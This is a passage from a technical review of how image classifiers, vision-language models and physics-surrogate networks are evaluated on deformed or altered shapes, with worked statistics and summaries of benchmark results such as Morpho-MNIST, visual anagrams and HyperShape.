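An evaluator could test the explanation by comparing each altered digit's distance from the original with the original's distance from its fifth-nearest training image, and counting how many of the five nearest neighbours stay the same after the change. If the explanation is right, the first distance should usually be much smaller and most of the neighbours should stay the same. Changes that affect many pixels without affecting legibility, such as thickening or a shift of two pixels, should also reduce the nearest-neighbour method's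 accuracy far more. The published recognition experiment doesn't include the thickened digits of GLOBAL, so it doesn't establish whether the method is robust to changes of shape in general or only to small ones.

### Accuracy against severity

Testing at one severity doesn't show how accuracy changes as the alterations become more severe. Of two models that are equally accurate at that severity, one may lose accuracy gradually from the start while the other may hold steady and then fail suddenly.

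*Predicting Deep Neural Network Generalization with Perturbation Response Curves* (2021) describes how to draw the whole curve of accuracy against severity. The evaluator chooses a minimum and maximum severity and the number of evenly spaced steps between them. At each step, the program shuffles the data, applies the perturbation to several batches of images and averages the model's accuracy over the batches. For fractures, the severity could be the width of the cut. Using the same digits at every step, with the cuts in the same places, would then be better because only the width would change.

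*The Misclassification Likelihood Matrix* (2024) reports a digit classifier's accuracy under 12 perturbations at 10 intensities each, using 10,000 MNIST images. Most of these perturbations change the quality of the image rather than the shape of the digit, but they show how much the accuracy curves can differ, which an average over all 12 would hide. Accuracy fell gradually with changes in brightness and contrast, but quickly with pixelation and zoom blur, to below 60% at the higher intensities.

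With snow and impulse noise, accuracy was slightly higher at the second intensity than at the first. The paper suggests that small amounts of these perturbations might act like extra training data and make the model more robust. This seems unlikely because the model was not trained any further during the test. Chance is a simpler explanation, and repeating the test with new random noise would show whether the rise persists.

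Intensity levels aren't comparable across perturbations. Intensity 5 might leave a brightened digit perfectly legible and a pixelated one unreadable, so a steeper accuracy curve can mean only that the evaluator chose larger steps. Plotting accuracy against the error rate of human readers would put different perturbations on a common scale. The average change in pixel values is easier to compute but is a weaker measure of legibility.

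Results should also be reported separately for each type of change. The convolutional network's 6.5% error rate on altered LOCAL digits could combine 3% on swollen digits with 10% on fractured ones, or the reverse, and the two cases would need different remedies. With about 3,333 digits of each type, the interval at this error rate is still narrow, at ±0.9 points. Splitting each type by class leaves about 333 digits per group and widens the interval to ±2.7 points, which is precise enough to find a class that fails badly but not to rank all ten classes.

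### Comparing each digit with its altered copy

A drop in accuracy is a net figure. Some digits that the model had right become wrong after the change, and some that it had wrong become right. Suppose an evaluator tests two models on 1,000 digits and on altered copies of the same digits:

| | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 10 | 5 points |
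| Model B | 160 | 110 | 5 points |

The drops are equal, but the alteration affected the correctness of 70 answers from Model A and 270 from Model B. Only a paired comparison, which matches each digit with its own altered copy, reveals this. It also gives the right margin of error for the drop. If b digits go from right to wrong and c from wrong to right, out of n, the standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

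The 95% interval is about twice that on either side, or ±1.6 points for Model A and ±3.3 points for Model B.

A useless model can also have a small drop in accuracy. One that answers "7" to everything has an accuracy of about 10% both before and after the change, so its drop is zero. Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, argue that a drop in accuracy is a reasonable measure for a single model but a poor one for comparing several. They propose scoring each pair of original and altered images by its effective invariance. This score is √(pq) if the model gives both images the same class, with confidences p and q, and 0 if the classes differ. For example, confidences of 0.9 and 0.4 give 0.6. The model's overall score is the average over all pairs.

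This score needs no labels, so it can be used when the correct answers are unknown. But because it doesn't measure correctness, a model that confidently calls a 3 an 8 both before and after the change also scores well. The model that always answers "7" would get a perfect score if it were fully confident. Labels are available in a test on altered digits, so an evaluator can report accuracy next to the paired score. Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, likewise argue for measuring the stability of a model's output separately from its accuracy.

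### The average and the worst case

A swelling can go almost anywhere on a digit. LOCAL gives each altered digit one random alteration, so a model's accuracy is an average over random placements. Nearly every digit may still have some placement that makes the model fail.

An evaluator could make 20 copies of each digit, each with the swelling in a different place. The average accuracy is the share of all copies that the model classifies correctly, and the worst-case accuracy is the share of digits for which it gets all 20 right. Suppose the average accuracy is 95%. If the mistakes are all on the same 5% of digits, the worst-case accuracy is also 95%. If every copy has an independent 5% chance of a mistake, the worst-case accuracy is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

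The first pattern suggests that the model can't handle particular digits, and the second that it is fragile in general. The worst-case figure falls as the number of copies grows, so it is hard to interpret without that number. A deliberate search for damaging placements would probably find worse ones than 20 random draws would. The worst-case figure matters more when someone is trying to fool the system, because they will look for the most damaging alterations, and less when the alterations are close to random, like those from a worn-out pen.

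### Response to deformation relative to noise

A neural network outputs one number for each class, and these numbers can change a lot without affecting accuracy, as long as the same class still has the highest number. In *Pooling is neither necessary nor sufficient for appropriate deformation stability in CNNs*, Ruderman, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2018) therefore measured how much the numbers inside the network changed when they warped small photographs by moving a grid of nine control points up to 2 pixels in each direction. They divided this change by the typical distance between the numbers for two unrelated images, so that a network wouldn't look unstable just because its numbers were large.

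Petrini and colleagues added a comparison with noise. Write f(x) for the network's output on image x, τx for the image after a random smooth deformation, η for random noise spread over all the pixels, and z for another test image. They define

D = typical ‖f(τx) − f(x)‖² ÷ typical ‖f(x) − f(z)‖²

G = typical ‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖² ÷ typical ‖f(x) − f(z)‖²

R = D / G.

D is the plain response to deformation, G is the response to noise, and R is the relative response. "Typical" means the median. The noise is as large as the average difference in pixel values between τx and x, so both perturbations change the image by the same amount. An R of 1 means the network responds as strongly to a smooth deformation as to the noise. An R of 0.01 means its squared response to the deformation is a hundredth of its squared response to the noise. The standard deformation moves pixels by about one pixel.

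Petrini and colleagues trained 15 kinds of network on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, five times each. They then compared these measures with the error on held-out, undeformed photographs. They did the same for MNIST and three other collections. The correlations with held-out error, computed on logarithms, were:

| Images | D (deformation) | G (noise) | R (relative) |
|---|---|---|---|
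| CIFAR10 | 0.62 | −0.85 | 0.97 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.72 | −0.68 | 0.94 |
| MNIST | 0.71 | −0.43 | 0.75 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.87 | −0.28 | 0.81 |
| Tiny ImageNet (photographs) | 0.69 | −0.66 | 0.74 |

The negative correlations in the middle column mean that better networks respond more strongly to noise. This explains why the response D was a poor guide to performance on CIFAR10. A good network's output is generally steep, which raises D, while its particular insensitivity to deformations lowers D. Dividing D by G corrects for the general steepness and gives R. If two networks both have D = 0.02 but one has G = 0.04 and the other G = 0.5, their values of R are 0.5 and 0.04.

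Petrini and colleagues illustrate the steepness with an artificial task in which the classes form parallel stripes, so the class depends only on the position across the stripes. Two training points on either side of a border may be close together across the stripes but far apart along them. If a network's output depends only on the position across the stripes, it has to change within that short distance, so it is steep there. If the output also depends on the position along the stripes, it can change gradually over the whole distance between the points, but the network will place the border less accurately.

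For CIFAR10 they fitted the relation

held-out error ≈ 0.2 √R.

An error of 5% corresponds to √R = 0.25, or R ≈ 0.06. Because of the square root, R is four times smaller when the error is halved. The fit is only for CIFAR10, where R has its largest advantage over the plain response. On MNIST, R correlates only slightly better, and on house numbers the plain response correlates better.

R was close to 1 in every untrained network. After training, it was generally between 0.01 and 0.1 in modern convolutional networks but rose above 1 in a fully connected network. In a small LeNet-type convolutional network, it was about 0.6 on CIFAR10 and above 1 on the other datasets. The two networks that lost 7.2 and 5.4 points on altered Morpho-MNIST digits belong to these two older types, so a modern convolutional network might lose less. This is only a guess, because a fracture isn't a smooth deformation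 and R doesn't measure accuracy on deformed images.

The same method could help with the unanswered question about nearest neighbours. An evaluator could replace τ with a fracture and compare each classifier's response with its response to noise of equal size. If the convolutional network's output changes much more under the fracture than under the noise, the break itself is disrupting its predictions. If the two responses are similar, the network is sensitive to changes in general, and almost any change of that size would do as much harm.

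### Later tests of the relation

In *How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training*, Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues (2022) added noise to the CIFAR10 images before training to check whether the correlation across 15 kinds of network was peculiar to clean benchmark photographs. R still rose and fell with the error. They found the same pattern in an artificial task where each image contains two lit pixels and the network has to decide whether the distance between them is above or below a threshold.

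The artificial task also shows how a network can become less sensitive to deformation and more sensitive to noise at the same time. The trained networks average over neighbouring positions (pooling). This discards the exact position of a feature, so a small displacement makes little difference. Each layer sets negative values to zero before averaging, so the remaining noise is all positive and accumulates from layer to layer instead of cancelling.

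In *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data*, Tomasini and Wyart (2024) suggest why low error and low sensitivity go together. They generated artificial data in which each class consists of parts, the parts consist of smaller parts, and the empty space between parts lets them shift slightly without changing the class. Their networks learned this hierarchy and became insensitive to small shifts at the same training-set size. On this account, low sensitivity comes with learning the right structure and isn't necessarily a separate cause of low error, so reducing R by some other means might not improve a network much.

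Fully connected networks seem to have more trouble learning this insensitivity. *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks* (2022) uses the relative response to explain why these networks can do worse on images when they learn features than when their features barely change during training. The learned features make the output less smooth along deformations. Petrini (2023), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks*, draws the same contrast with convolutional networks, which are much better suited to this insensitivity.

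All of this work comes from one research group in Lausanne. The closest independent evidence is a study by Deng and colleagues, who computed effective invariance for 150 models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They rotated the photographs by 90, 180 and 270 degrees or removed the colour. Models with higher effective invariance were more accurate, with correlations above 0.8 for both kinds of change. This was true for the usual held-out photographs and for sketches, artistic renderings and other unusual images.

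The correlation also depended on the choice of measure. When Deng and colleagues replaced their score with a standard measure of the difference between two lists of class probabilities, the correlation was still strong on the held-out photographs but weak on most of the other sets they compared. Part of the correlation with their own score may also come from how the score is calculated. More accurate models may tend to be more confident, and confidence raises the score even if the share of matching answers stays the same.

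Quarter-turn rotations and the loss of colour are very different from small smooth deformations, and effective invariance doesn't include a comparison with noise. The study therefore supports a general link between stable predictions and low error, but it doesn't test the formula 0.2√R. No other group appears to have refitted that formula, so an evaluator should not use it to predict error rates on other images from a measured R.

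## Results beyond handwritten digits

A good digit classifier still labels a swollen 3 as a 3. In most of the larger tests, however, changing the shape also changes the correct answer, so a model that repeats its original answer is wrong. These tests rearrange the parts of an object, add a leg to an animal or bend the outline of a soft body.

### The same pieces in a different arrangement

A classifier can recognise many objects from small local features, such as a patch of fur, without using the overall shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with pairs of images made from the same 16 square pieces. For example, the pieces form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other.

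An image generator made the pieces by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. At each step, the program calculated a correction for each of the two arrangements and combined them, so the same pieces gradually came to fit both animals.

The test has 72 pairs of images, drawn from nine kinds of animal. A model's configural shape score is the share of pairs in which it classifies both images correctly. Guessing gives 1/9 × 1/9, or about 1.2%. A model that used only the contents of the pieces, not their arrangement, would classify both images in a pair as the same animal and score zero.

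Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained image-recognition networks. Four of them show how little accuracy on ordinary photographs predicts the score:

| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet (%) | Configural shape score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | 61.3 | 5.5 |
| ViT-B/16, trained on class labels | 76.4 | 23.6 |
| ViT-B/16, trained on captions (SigLIP) | 75.0 | 77.8 |
| DINOv2-B/14, trained without labels | 84.1 | 61.1 |

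The two ViT-B/16 networks are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and combine information across them using a mechanism called attention. They are almost equally accurate on ImageNet, but one gets 17 of the 72 pairs right and the other 56. With so few pairs, each score has a 95% interval of about ±10 percentage points, but that is far too small to explain the difference. SigLIP learned from captions as well as from many more images, so the comparison doesn't show what causes the difference.

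BagNet-33 serves as a control. Each of its units receives a region at most 33 pixels wide, so it can use the joins between pieces but not the whole animal. Its score is close to chance, which suggests that the joins alone are not enough to determine the answer.

Doshi and colleagues also restricted which patches each patch could draw on in DINOv2's middle layers. The score fell sharply when they allowed only patches up to two steps away, but hardly changed when they allowed only more distant ones. DINOv2 therefore does seem to compare distant parts of the animal.

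People took the same test, with each image shown for 750 milliseconds and then covered by random grey pixels. The best networks came close to the human score. This differs considerably from the older view that image-recognition networks don't use overall shape, although it applies only to some networks.

All the images look like paintings in black on a grey background, so a network trained on photographs may score low just because it is bad at recognizing paintings. An evaluator could check this by testing the network on paintings of the same animals in the same style whose pieces don't also have to form a second animal.

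In an earlier test, Baker and Elder cut each silhouette along its horizontal midline, flipped the lower half and rejoined the halves. Doshi and colleagues point out that this leaves a symmetrical shape unchanged, and that a plain silhouette can hide small changes in the arrangement of the parts.

### Does reliance on shape make a model robust?

Researchers have more often measured shape bias, which is a preference rather than an ability. They use images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin, and compute

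shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

When an image's shape and texture conflict, people choose the shape about 95% of the time, while ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, chooses the texture 70–80% of the time. Geirhos and colleagues repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of various paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A network trained on the repainted images relied more on shape and was more robust to most of the image changes they tried. They suggested that increasing shape bias would improve robustness, and many later researchers adopted the idea.

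Qiu, Kan and colleagues, in *Shape-biased CNNs are Not Always Superior in Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2024), found that this holds on average but not for every kind of change. They trained two copies of ResNet-50 on 64 classes of animals and 64 classes of man-made objects. For the shape-biased copy, they replaced about half the training images with versions that keep mainly the outlines. For the texture-biased copy, they replaced about half with versions whose patches they had shuffled. They then tested both on 15 kinds of corrupted image, including these:

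| Corruption | Shape-biased network (% correct) | Texture-biased network (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 32.1 | 23.4 |
| Snow | 39.5 | 28.3 |
| Defocus blur | 42.4 | 42.7 |
| Zoom blur | 44.2 | 50.8 |
| Elastic warp | 56.6 | 60.5 |
| Average of all 15 | 45.6 | 41.3 |

The texture-biased network did better on the elastic warp and on all four kinds of blur, though its lead on defocus blur was negligible. The elastic warp is the closest of the 15 corruptions to a controlled shape change. Qiu and colleagues explain that warps and blurs alter shape more than texture, which makes texture the more reliable cue. Someone who expects deformed shapes therefore can't assume a shape-biased network is the better choice.

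Two networks trained with a different method showed the same pattern. The one trained on shifted, sheared and rotated images recognised 69.6% of the warped images, and the one trained on images with altered colours recognised 64.4%. This is weaker evidence about texture, because shearing and rotating an image is a bit like warping it. The first network may have done better only because its training images were more like the test images.

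Whether shape or texture is more useful also depends on the class of object. Qiu and colleagues trained separate networks on images reduced to either shape or texture. The texture network was more accurate on animals (74% against 69%), and the shape network was more accurate on man-made objects (71% against 62%). Texture is needed to tell a zebra from a horse, for example, whereas an outline is usually enough to tell a chair from a table.

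Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila (2024), in *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness*, reject the general claim that shape bias makes networks more robust. They trained ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes, once for each of 39 kinds of altered training image, and tested the networks on 17 sets of unfamiliar images. Five sets change the style, for example by turning photographs into sketches, and 12 add noise, blur or similar damage. Networks with more shape bias usually did better on the style sets and worse on the damaged ones.

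The result for the style sets is partly circular because one of the five sets consists of the same mixed images that Golpayegani and colleagues used to measure shape bias. If they scored those images by shape, a network that gave more shape answers would score higher on both measures.

The result for damaged images is hard to reconcile with that of Qiu and colleagues, whose shape-biased network was clearly better on noisy images. The two teams increased shape bias in different ways, and the training method may matter more than the bias. Golpayegani and colleagues' own results also suggest this, because two methods that both deform the objects in training images had opposite effects on accuracy. Training on images with a wavy elastic warp lowered average accuracy on the 17 sets by 3.5 points, while training on images stretched along a grid raised it from 38.9% to 43.0%.

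Some of the confusion comes from the definition of shape bias, which counts only the images for which a network gives either the shape or the texture answer. A network can therefore increase its shape bias just by getting worse at textures. Suppose a network gives the shape answer for 20 of 100 mixed images, the texture answer for 10 and some other answer for 70. Its shape bias is 20/30, or 67%. A second network gives 60 shape answers and 40 texture answers, so its shape bias is only 60%, although it recognised three times as many shapes.

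The anagrams avoid this problem because texture can't separate the two images in a pair. Doshi and colleagues found that three common methods of increasing shape bias, including training on repainted images, raised the configural shape score little or not at all. Across the 86 networks, robustness to noise correlated at 0.81 with the configural score and 0.62 with shape bias. These results suggest that shape bias, which researchers have been arguing about, is a poor measure of shape recognition. The correlations don't prove that better use of shape causes robustness, since the strongest networks may be better at both.

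### Questions about altered objects

A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and replies in text. Most chatbots that accept pictures use one. Because these models learn from huge amounts of text as well as images, they can often answer a question such as "How many legs does this animal have?" from general knowledge, without inspecting the picture.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, tested models on pictures altered so that general knowledge would give the wrong answer. They used an image generator to make pictures of 91 animals and then add one leg to each, giving 23 three-legged birds and 68 five-legged mammals. They also changed well-known logos, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and altered flags, chess positions, game boards, optical illusions and grids of repeated symbols. People checked the pictures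 and removed unclear ones.

Five models correctly answered every question about a smaller set of unaltered images. Their average accuracy on the altered images was 17.05%. This overstates how well they did, because the optical illusions have yes-or-no answers and guessing gives 50%. The average over the other six subjects is about 11%.

Vo and colleagues later added more models. The accuracies for the two subjects closest to a change of shape, and for all seven subjects, were:

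| Model | Animals (%) | Logos (%) | All seven (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0 | 2.0 | 16.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.0 | 2.7 | 16.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 13.9 |
| o3 | 0.9 | 7.6 | 18.5 |
| o4-mini | 0.2 | 9.3 | 20.3 |
| Grok-4 | 2.6 | 7.8 | 17.7 |
| GPT-5 | 4.8 | 15.0 | 30.7 |
| Moondream-2B | 74.4 | 16.9 | 33.3 |
| Molmo-72B | 48.9 | 9.2 | 36.4 |

GPT-5 did best of the general-purpose models, largely because it counted the chess pieces correctly 85% of the time. Without chess, its average is about 22%, compared with 16% for o4-mini.

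The original five models gave the usual number of legs in 94% of their answers about altered animals. When asked directly whether an altered subject was the normal version, for example with "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" for a five-legged puma, they answered correctly only 25% of the time across all seven subjects.

The pictures weren't too hard for people. Vo and colleagues showed them to 78 volunteers for between 0.2 and 2 seconds. Volunteers given 0.2 seconds counted the legs of altered animals correctly 50% of the time, and those given 2 seconds were correct 94% of the time. The Morpho-MNIST digits lack this kind of test with human readers, although this one covers only the animals.

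### Why the models miscount

Vo and colleagues attribute the errors to general knowledge that overrides the image, and some of their experiments support this. Removing the background or otherwise making the subject less familiar raised average accuracy from 17% to 38%. Writing the subject's name at the top of the image lowered it from 17% to 13%. Telling the models to answer only from what was visible raised accuracy by just 2 points.

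They also examined LLaVA-OneVision, a small model with an image-processing part and a language part. A simple classifier trained on the output of the image-processing part distinguished four-legged from five-legged mammals with 95% accuracy. The complete model was right half the time, no better than chance, and answered "4" for 99% of the five-legged mammals.

This seems to show that the model encodes the information but does not use it. However, the image generator made the five-legged animals by editing in a leg, so if the four-legged ones were not similarly edited, the classifier could have learned to detect traces of editing instead of counting legs. Morpho-MNIST avoids this problem by letting evaluators resize the unaltered digits too. Here, an evaluator could use the generator to redraw one leg on each four-legged animal.

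General knowledge also can't explain all the errors. In another experiment, Vo and colleagues showed o4-mini a normal animal and a five-legged one, both labelled, and warned it that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. The share of answers with the usual number fell from 97% to 13%, but accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 8%, because most answers were now wrong in some other way. GPT-4.1 improved much more, from 10% to 61%. So at least one model had trouble counting the legs even when it didn't give the usual number.

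Moondream-2B and Molmo-72B did much better on animals, probably because their developers trained them to point at objects. Moondream's counting function returns a list of positions, and Vo and colleagues took the length of the list as the count. Molmo-72B didn't always point, but when it did, it counted the legs correctly 90% of the time. Telling a general-purpose model to locate each leg before counting helped very little, so the training seems to matter more than the wording of the question.

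### More recent tests of vision-language models

*CounterCount* (2026) reports a smaller but still large drop. Sixteen vision-language models counted parts correctly in 91.6% of ordinary images and 49.5% of altered ones, while people remained close to perfect. Most wrong answers again gave the usual number of parts. Accuracy on altered images depends strongly on the choice of models and images (it was 2% on Vo and colleagues' animals), so neither figure shows how often these models overlook altered shapes in general.

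*Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 on images edited to contradict what is usually true. It covers more than shape, but the pairs of scores are informative:

| Subject | GPT-5, original (%) | GPT-5, edited (%) | Claude Sonnet 4, original (%) | Claude Sonnet 4, edited (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 97.1 | 57.7 | 88.8 | 62.3 |
| Counting | 93.2 | 15.1 | 84.1 | 19.5 |
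| Fashion | 67.8 | 44.3 | 55.5 | 42.6 |
| Industry | 72.6 | 85.1 | 77.7 | 67.3 |
| Medical | 60.8 | 31.5 | 47.6 | 41.5 |

On the medical images, GPT-5 was 13 points more accurate than Claude Sonnet 4 before the edits and 10 points less accurate after them. Someone choosing between the two based only on the original images would have picked the one that did worse on the edited images. On the industrial images, GPT-5 did better after the edits than before, so an edit that contradicts expectations doesn't always make the question harder.

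GPT-5, Grok-4 and Claude Sonnet 4 all date from 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to models released in 2026, which may well count more carefully or use tools such as zooming more. When o4-mini had such tools, it used them for only 30% of the questions but got about half of those right. The model itself decided when to use them, so those questions may have been easier than the rest.

### Predicting how altered shapes bend

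In the third kind of test, a model predicts the behaviour of a physical object. Surgeons, for example, could use a fast prediction of how a liver deforms when they pull on it. Engineers usually calculate this with the finite element method, which divides the object into many small pieces and solves the equations of elasticity for all of them together. The method is accurate but slow, so researchers train neural networks to imitate its results.

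Widmer and colleagues built HyperShape to test such networks on many shapes. Each simulation holds a random part of the surface in place and pulls at another random point. The network receives the shape, the fixed part and the force, and predicts how far every point inside the body moves. Because each shape bends differently, Widmer and colleagues run new simulations for each one.

They make the shapes by letting a circle, a sphere or a real liver flow along random velocity fields. Their sets differ mainly in the length scale σ and the magnitude m of these fields:

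| Set | Starting shape | Number of shapes | Simulations per shape | Deformations, as (σ, m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | Circle | 1 | 10,000 | (0.2, 4), (0.1, 1) |
| Mild | Circle | 500 | 50 | (0.1, 0.5) |
| Strong | Circle | 1,000 | 50 | (0.2, 4), (0.1, 1) |
| Shifted | Circle | 500 | 50 | (0.2, 2), (0.05, 1) |
| Sphere-based | Sphere | 1,000 | 20 | (0.2, 4), (0.1, 4), (0.05, 1) |
| Liver-based | One real liver | 500 | 20 | (0.2, 2), (0.1, 1), (0.05, 1) |
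| Real livers | None | 92 | 100 | None |

In every set with more than one shape, all simulations of a given shape go together into either the training, validation or test data. There are up to 100 simulations per shape, so if Widmer and colleagues had divided them at random, practically every test shape would also have appeared in training with other forces. The test would then have measured how well a network handles new forces on shapes it was trained on.

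The error is the size of the mistake relative to the size of the true movement:

relative error = √(Σ‖ûᵢ − uᵢ‖²) / √(Σ‖uᵢ‖²),

where uᵢ is the true displacement of point i and ûᵢ is the predicted one. If every true displacement is 10 mm and every prediction is off by 1 mm, the error is 10%. A network that predicted no movement at all would have an error of exactly 100%.

### Errors on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of shape

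Widmer and colleagues tested five networks. U-Net, FNO and CNO describe the body on a regular grid, while GINO and Transolver use a cloud of points. Their average relative errors on flat shapes, in per cent, were:

| Training set | Test set | U-Net | FNO | CNO | GINO | Transolver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | Single | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Mild | Mild | 2.9 | 6.0 | 5.9 | 9.7 | 3.9 |
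| Strong | Strong | 12.1 | 18.9 | 11.8 | 29.2 | 14.3 |
| Strong | Shifted | 9.9 | 15.5 | 10.8 | 24.7 | 11.6 |
| Mild | Shifted | 18.9 | 33.9 | 24.2 | 52.4 | 21.7 |

Transolver had the smallest error on a single shape, but its error was about 25 times as large on the strong set. A benchmark with only one shape would have given a very misleading idea of how useful Transolver is.

In the fourth row, all five networks surprisingly had smaller errors outside their training distribution than inside it, probably because the shifted shapes are easier. Their broad bends have half the magnitude of those in the strong set (m = 2 instead of 4), and only the fine details are new. Shapes outside the training distribution are different, but not necessarily more difficult. To separate the effects of novelty and difficulty, an evaluator could also train the networks on shifted shapes and compare their errors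 on the same test shapes.

Widmer and colleagues measure how irregular a flat shape is with the isoperimetric ratio, 4πA/P², where A is the area and P the perimeter. A circle has the highest possible value:

- A circle of radius r has area πr² and perimeter 2πr, so its ratio is 4π × πr² / (2πr)² = 1.
- A square with sides of length 1 has a ratio of 4π/16, or about 0.785.
- A 4-by-1 rectangle has area 4 and perimeter 10, so its ratio is 16π/100, or about 0.50.

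On the strong set, all five networks had lower errors on shapes with a ratio closer to 1, which fits the explanation that the shifted shapes are easier. The ratio is a rough measure, though, because a plain 4-by-1 beam and a compact shape with many small dents can have similar ratios but would bend very differently.

Networks trained on the mild set made errors on the shifted shapes that were four to six and a half times as large as their errors on new mild shapes, and about twice as large as the errors of networks trained on the strong set. Both training sets contained 400 shapes, so the variety of shapes probably helped. But Widmer and colleagues also trained for 500 passes through the strong set and only 200 through the mild one, which may account for part of the advantage.

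Small differences in error between networks mean little here. Widmer and colleagues report that U-Net's error on the strong set was 12.1% in their main comparison, but averaged 9.1% over three training runs in a separate experiment with what they describe as the same final design. At 9.1%, U-Net would rank first instead of second, and its error would be slightly larger on the shifted shapes than on familiar ones.

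### From synthetic shapes to real livers

The real livers come from medical scans. Widmer and colleagues compared networks trained on them with networks trained on synthetic shapes. The errors on real livers, in per cent, were:

| Training set | U-Net | FNO | CNO | GINO | Transolver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real livers | 19.2 | 18.4 | 16.8 | 21.8 | 18.9 |
| Sphere-based | 33.5 | 36.2 | 36.5 | 140.7 | 81.0 |
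| Liver-based | 46.4 | 31.6 | 71.9 | 39.7 | 38.1 |

After training on sphere-based shapes, GINO had an error of 141%, which is worse than the error from predicting that the liver doesn't move. Both point-cloud networks did far better after training on deformed copies of one real liver. U-Net and CNO did better with the sphere-based shapes, possibly because that set has twice as many simulations. FNO, which is also a grid network, had a smaller error with the liver-based shapes, although Widmer and colleagues say that grid networks in general do better with the sphere-based ones.

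The first row is a less certain reference than it looks, because it comes from a test on only a tenth of the livers, and those nine or so could easily be a little easier or harder than the rest. The second row covers all 92 livers, and the third covers the 91 that Widmer and colleagues did not use as the starting shape.

For the networks trained on liver-based shapes, Widmer and colleagues also compared the error on each real liver with its Hausdorff distance from the starting liver. This is the greatest distance from any point on either surface to the nearest point on the other. Errors increased with this distance for all five networks. The result resembles a curve of accuracy against severity, but the changes here are natural differences between people's livers.

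Widmer and colleagues also trained U-Net, FNO and Transolver on 200, 400 and 800 shapes from the strong set, and errors on both the strong and the shifted shapes fell with each increase. The number of training shapes may also explain why all five networks had larger errors on real livers than on new sphere-based shapes, even though the sphere-based shapes vary more. The networks trained on about 74 livers, compared with 800 sphere-based shapes.

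### How the three kinds of test compare

All three kinds of test revealed large differences that did not show up in ordinary held-out results. Two networks with the same accuracy on photographs can differ threefold on anagrams, and a model that counts the legs of normal animals perfectly may fail on nearly every altered animal. In HyperShape, testing on new shapes made with the same settings did not reveal that networks trained on mild deformations did badly on stronger ones.

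The vision-language models mostly gave an answer that would have been right before the change, so they responded too little to the shape. The HyperShape networks did change their predictions, but often by the wrong amount. A low response to deformation went with low error in photograph classifiers, but it would be a defect in both of these cases.

The tests also differ in how reliably the evaluator knows the correct answer and the severity of the change. HyperShape calculates the answers and can vary m and σ smoothly, although its simulations assume that a liver is one uniform material. For animals with an extra leg, people have to confirm that the leg is visible, and the severity is always one leg. An anagram has no severity, because the pieces form either one animal or the other.

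## Detecting abnormal shapes with labelled examples

The most direct way to build a detector of abnormal shapes is to train a classifier on inputs labelled normal or abnormal. This can work very well for damage that resembles the training examples, but whether it works for other damage is much less certain.

### Normal or perturbed

In a second task, Castro and colleagues' four classifiers had to decide whether each digit in LOCAL was normal or perturbed (swollen or fractured). The training set contained about 40,000 perturbed digits, made with the same settings as those in the test set.

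| Classifier | Accuracy (%) | Errors avoided, compared with always answering "perturbed" (%) | Possible balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 65.10 | −5 | 49–74 |
| Support vector machine | 77.59 | 33 | 66–83 |
| Fully connected network | 88.25 | 65 | 82–91 |
| Convolutional network | 97.53 | 93 | 96–98 |

The first column is from Castro and colleagues, and the other two are calculated. Two-thirds of the digits in LOCAL are perturbed, so labelling every digit "perturbed" gives an accuracy of about 66.7%. Nearest neighbours does slightly worse than that. The support vector machine, at 77.59%, makes only about a third fewer mistakes than labelling every digit "perturbed".

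Castro and colleagues conclude from these accuracies that the task is harder than recognising ten digits. The accuracies understate the difference in difficulty, because always giving the same answer would be right only about a tenth of the time in digit recognition.

Balanced accuracy is a fairer measure. It averages the share of normal digits that the model classifies as normal and the share of perturbed digits that it classifies as perturbed. A model that always gives the same answer gets 100% on one share and 0% on the other, so it scores 50% whatever the mixture of normal and perturbed digits. AUROC doesn't depend on the mixture either.

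The published accuracies only show that the balanced accuracy of nearest neighbours lies between about 49% and 74%. The lower figure assumes that it recognised no normal digits. The upper figure assumes that it recognised all of them, in which case it must have caught 47.65% of the perturbed digits to reach 65.10% overall. The exact value can't be calculated without separate accuracies for normal and perturbed digits, which were not reported.

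Nearest neighbours scored below the constant answer, but a digit's neighbours do carry a little information about whether it is perturbed. If the labels of a digit's five neighbours were unrelated to its own, each neighbour would be perturbed with probability 2/3, and most of the five would be perturbed 79% of the time. With equal votes, the method would then be right about 79% of the perturbed digits and 21% of the normal ones, for an accuracy of 59.7%. The actual accuracy is more than 5 points higher.

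### Good at reading, poor at detecting

Nearest neighbours lost the least accuracy when classifying altered digits, and its insensitivity to the alterations probably also explains why it was the worst at detecting them. This explanation is inferred from two separate tables of results, and Castro and colleagues did not test it.

The inference is fairly safe for nearest neighbours, because the method uses the same pixel distances in both tasks. The stored images closest to a fractured 3 are probably other 3s with a similar slant and thickness. These are enough to identify the digit, but they may be whole, swollen or fractured.

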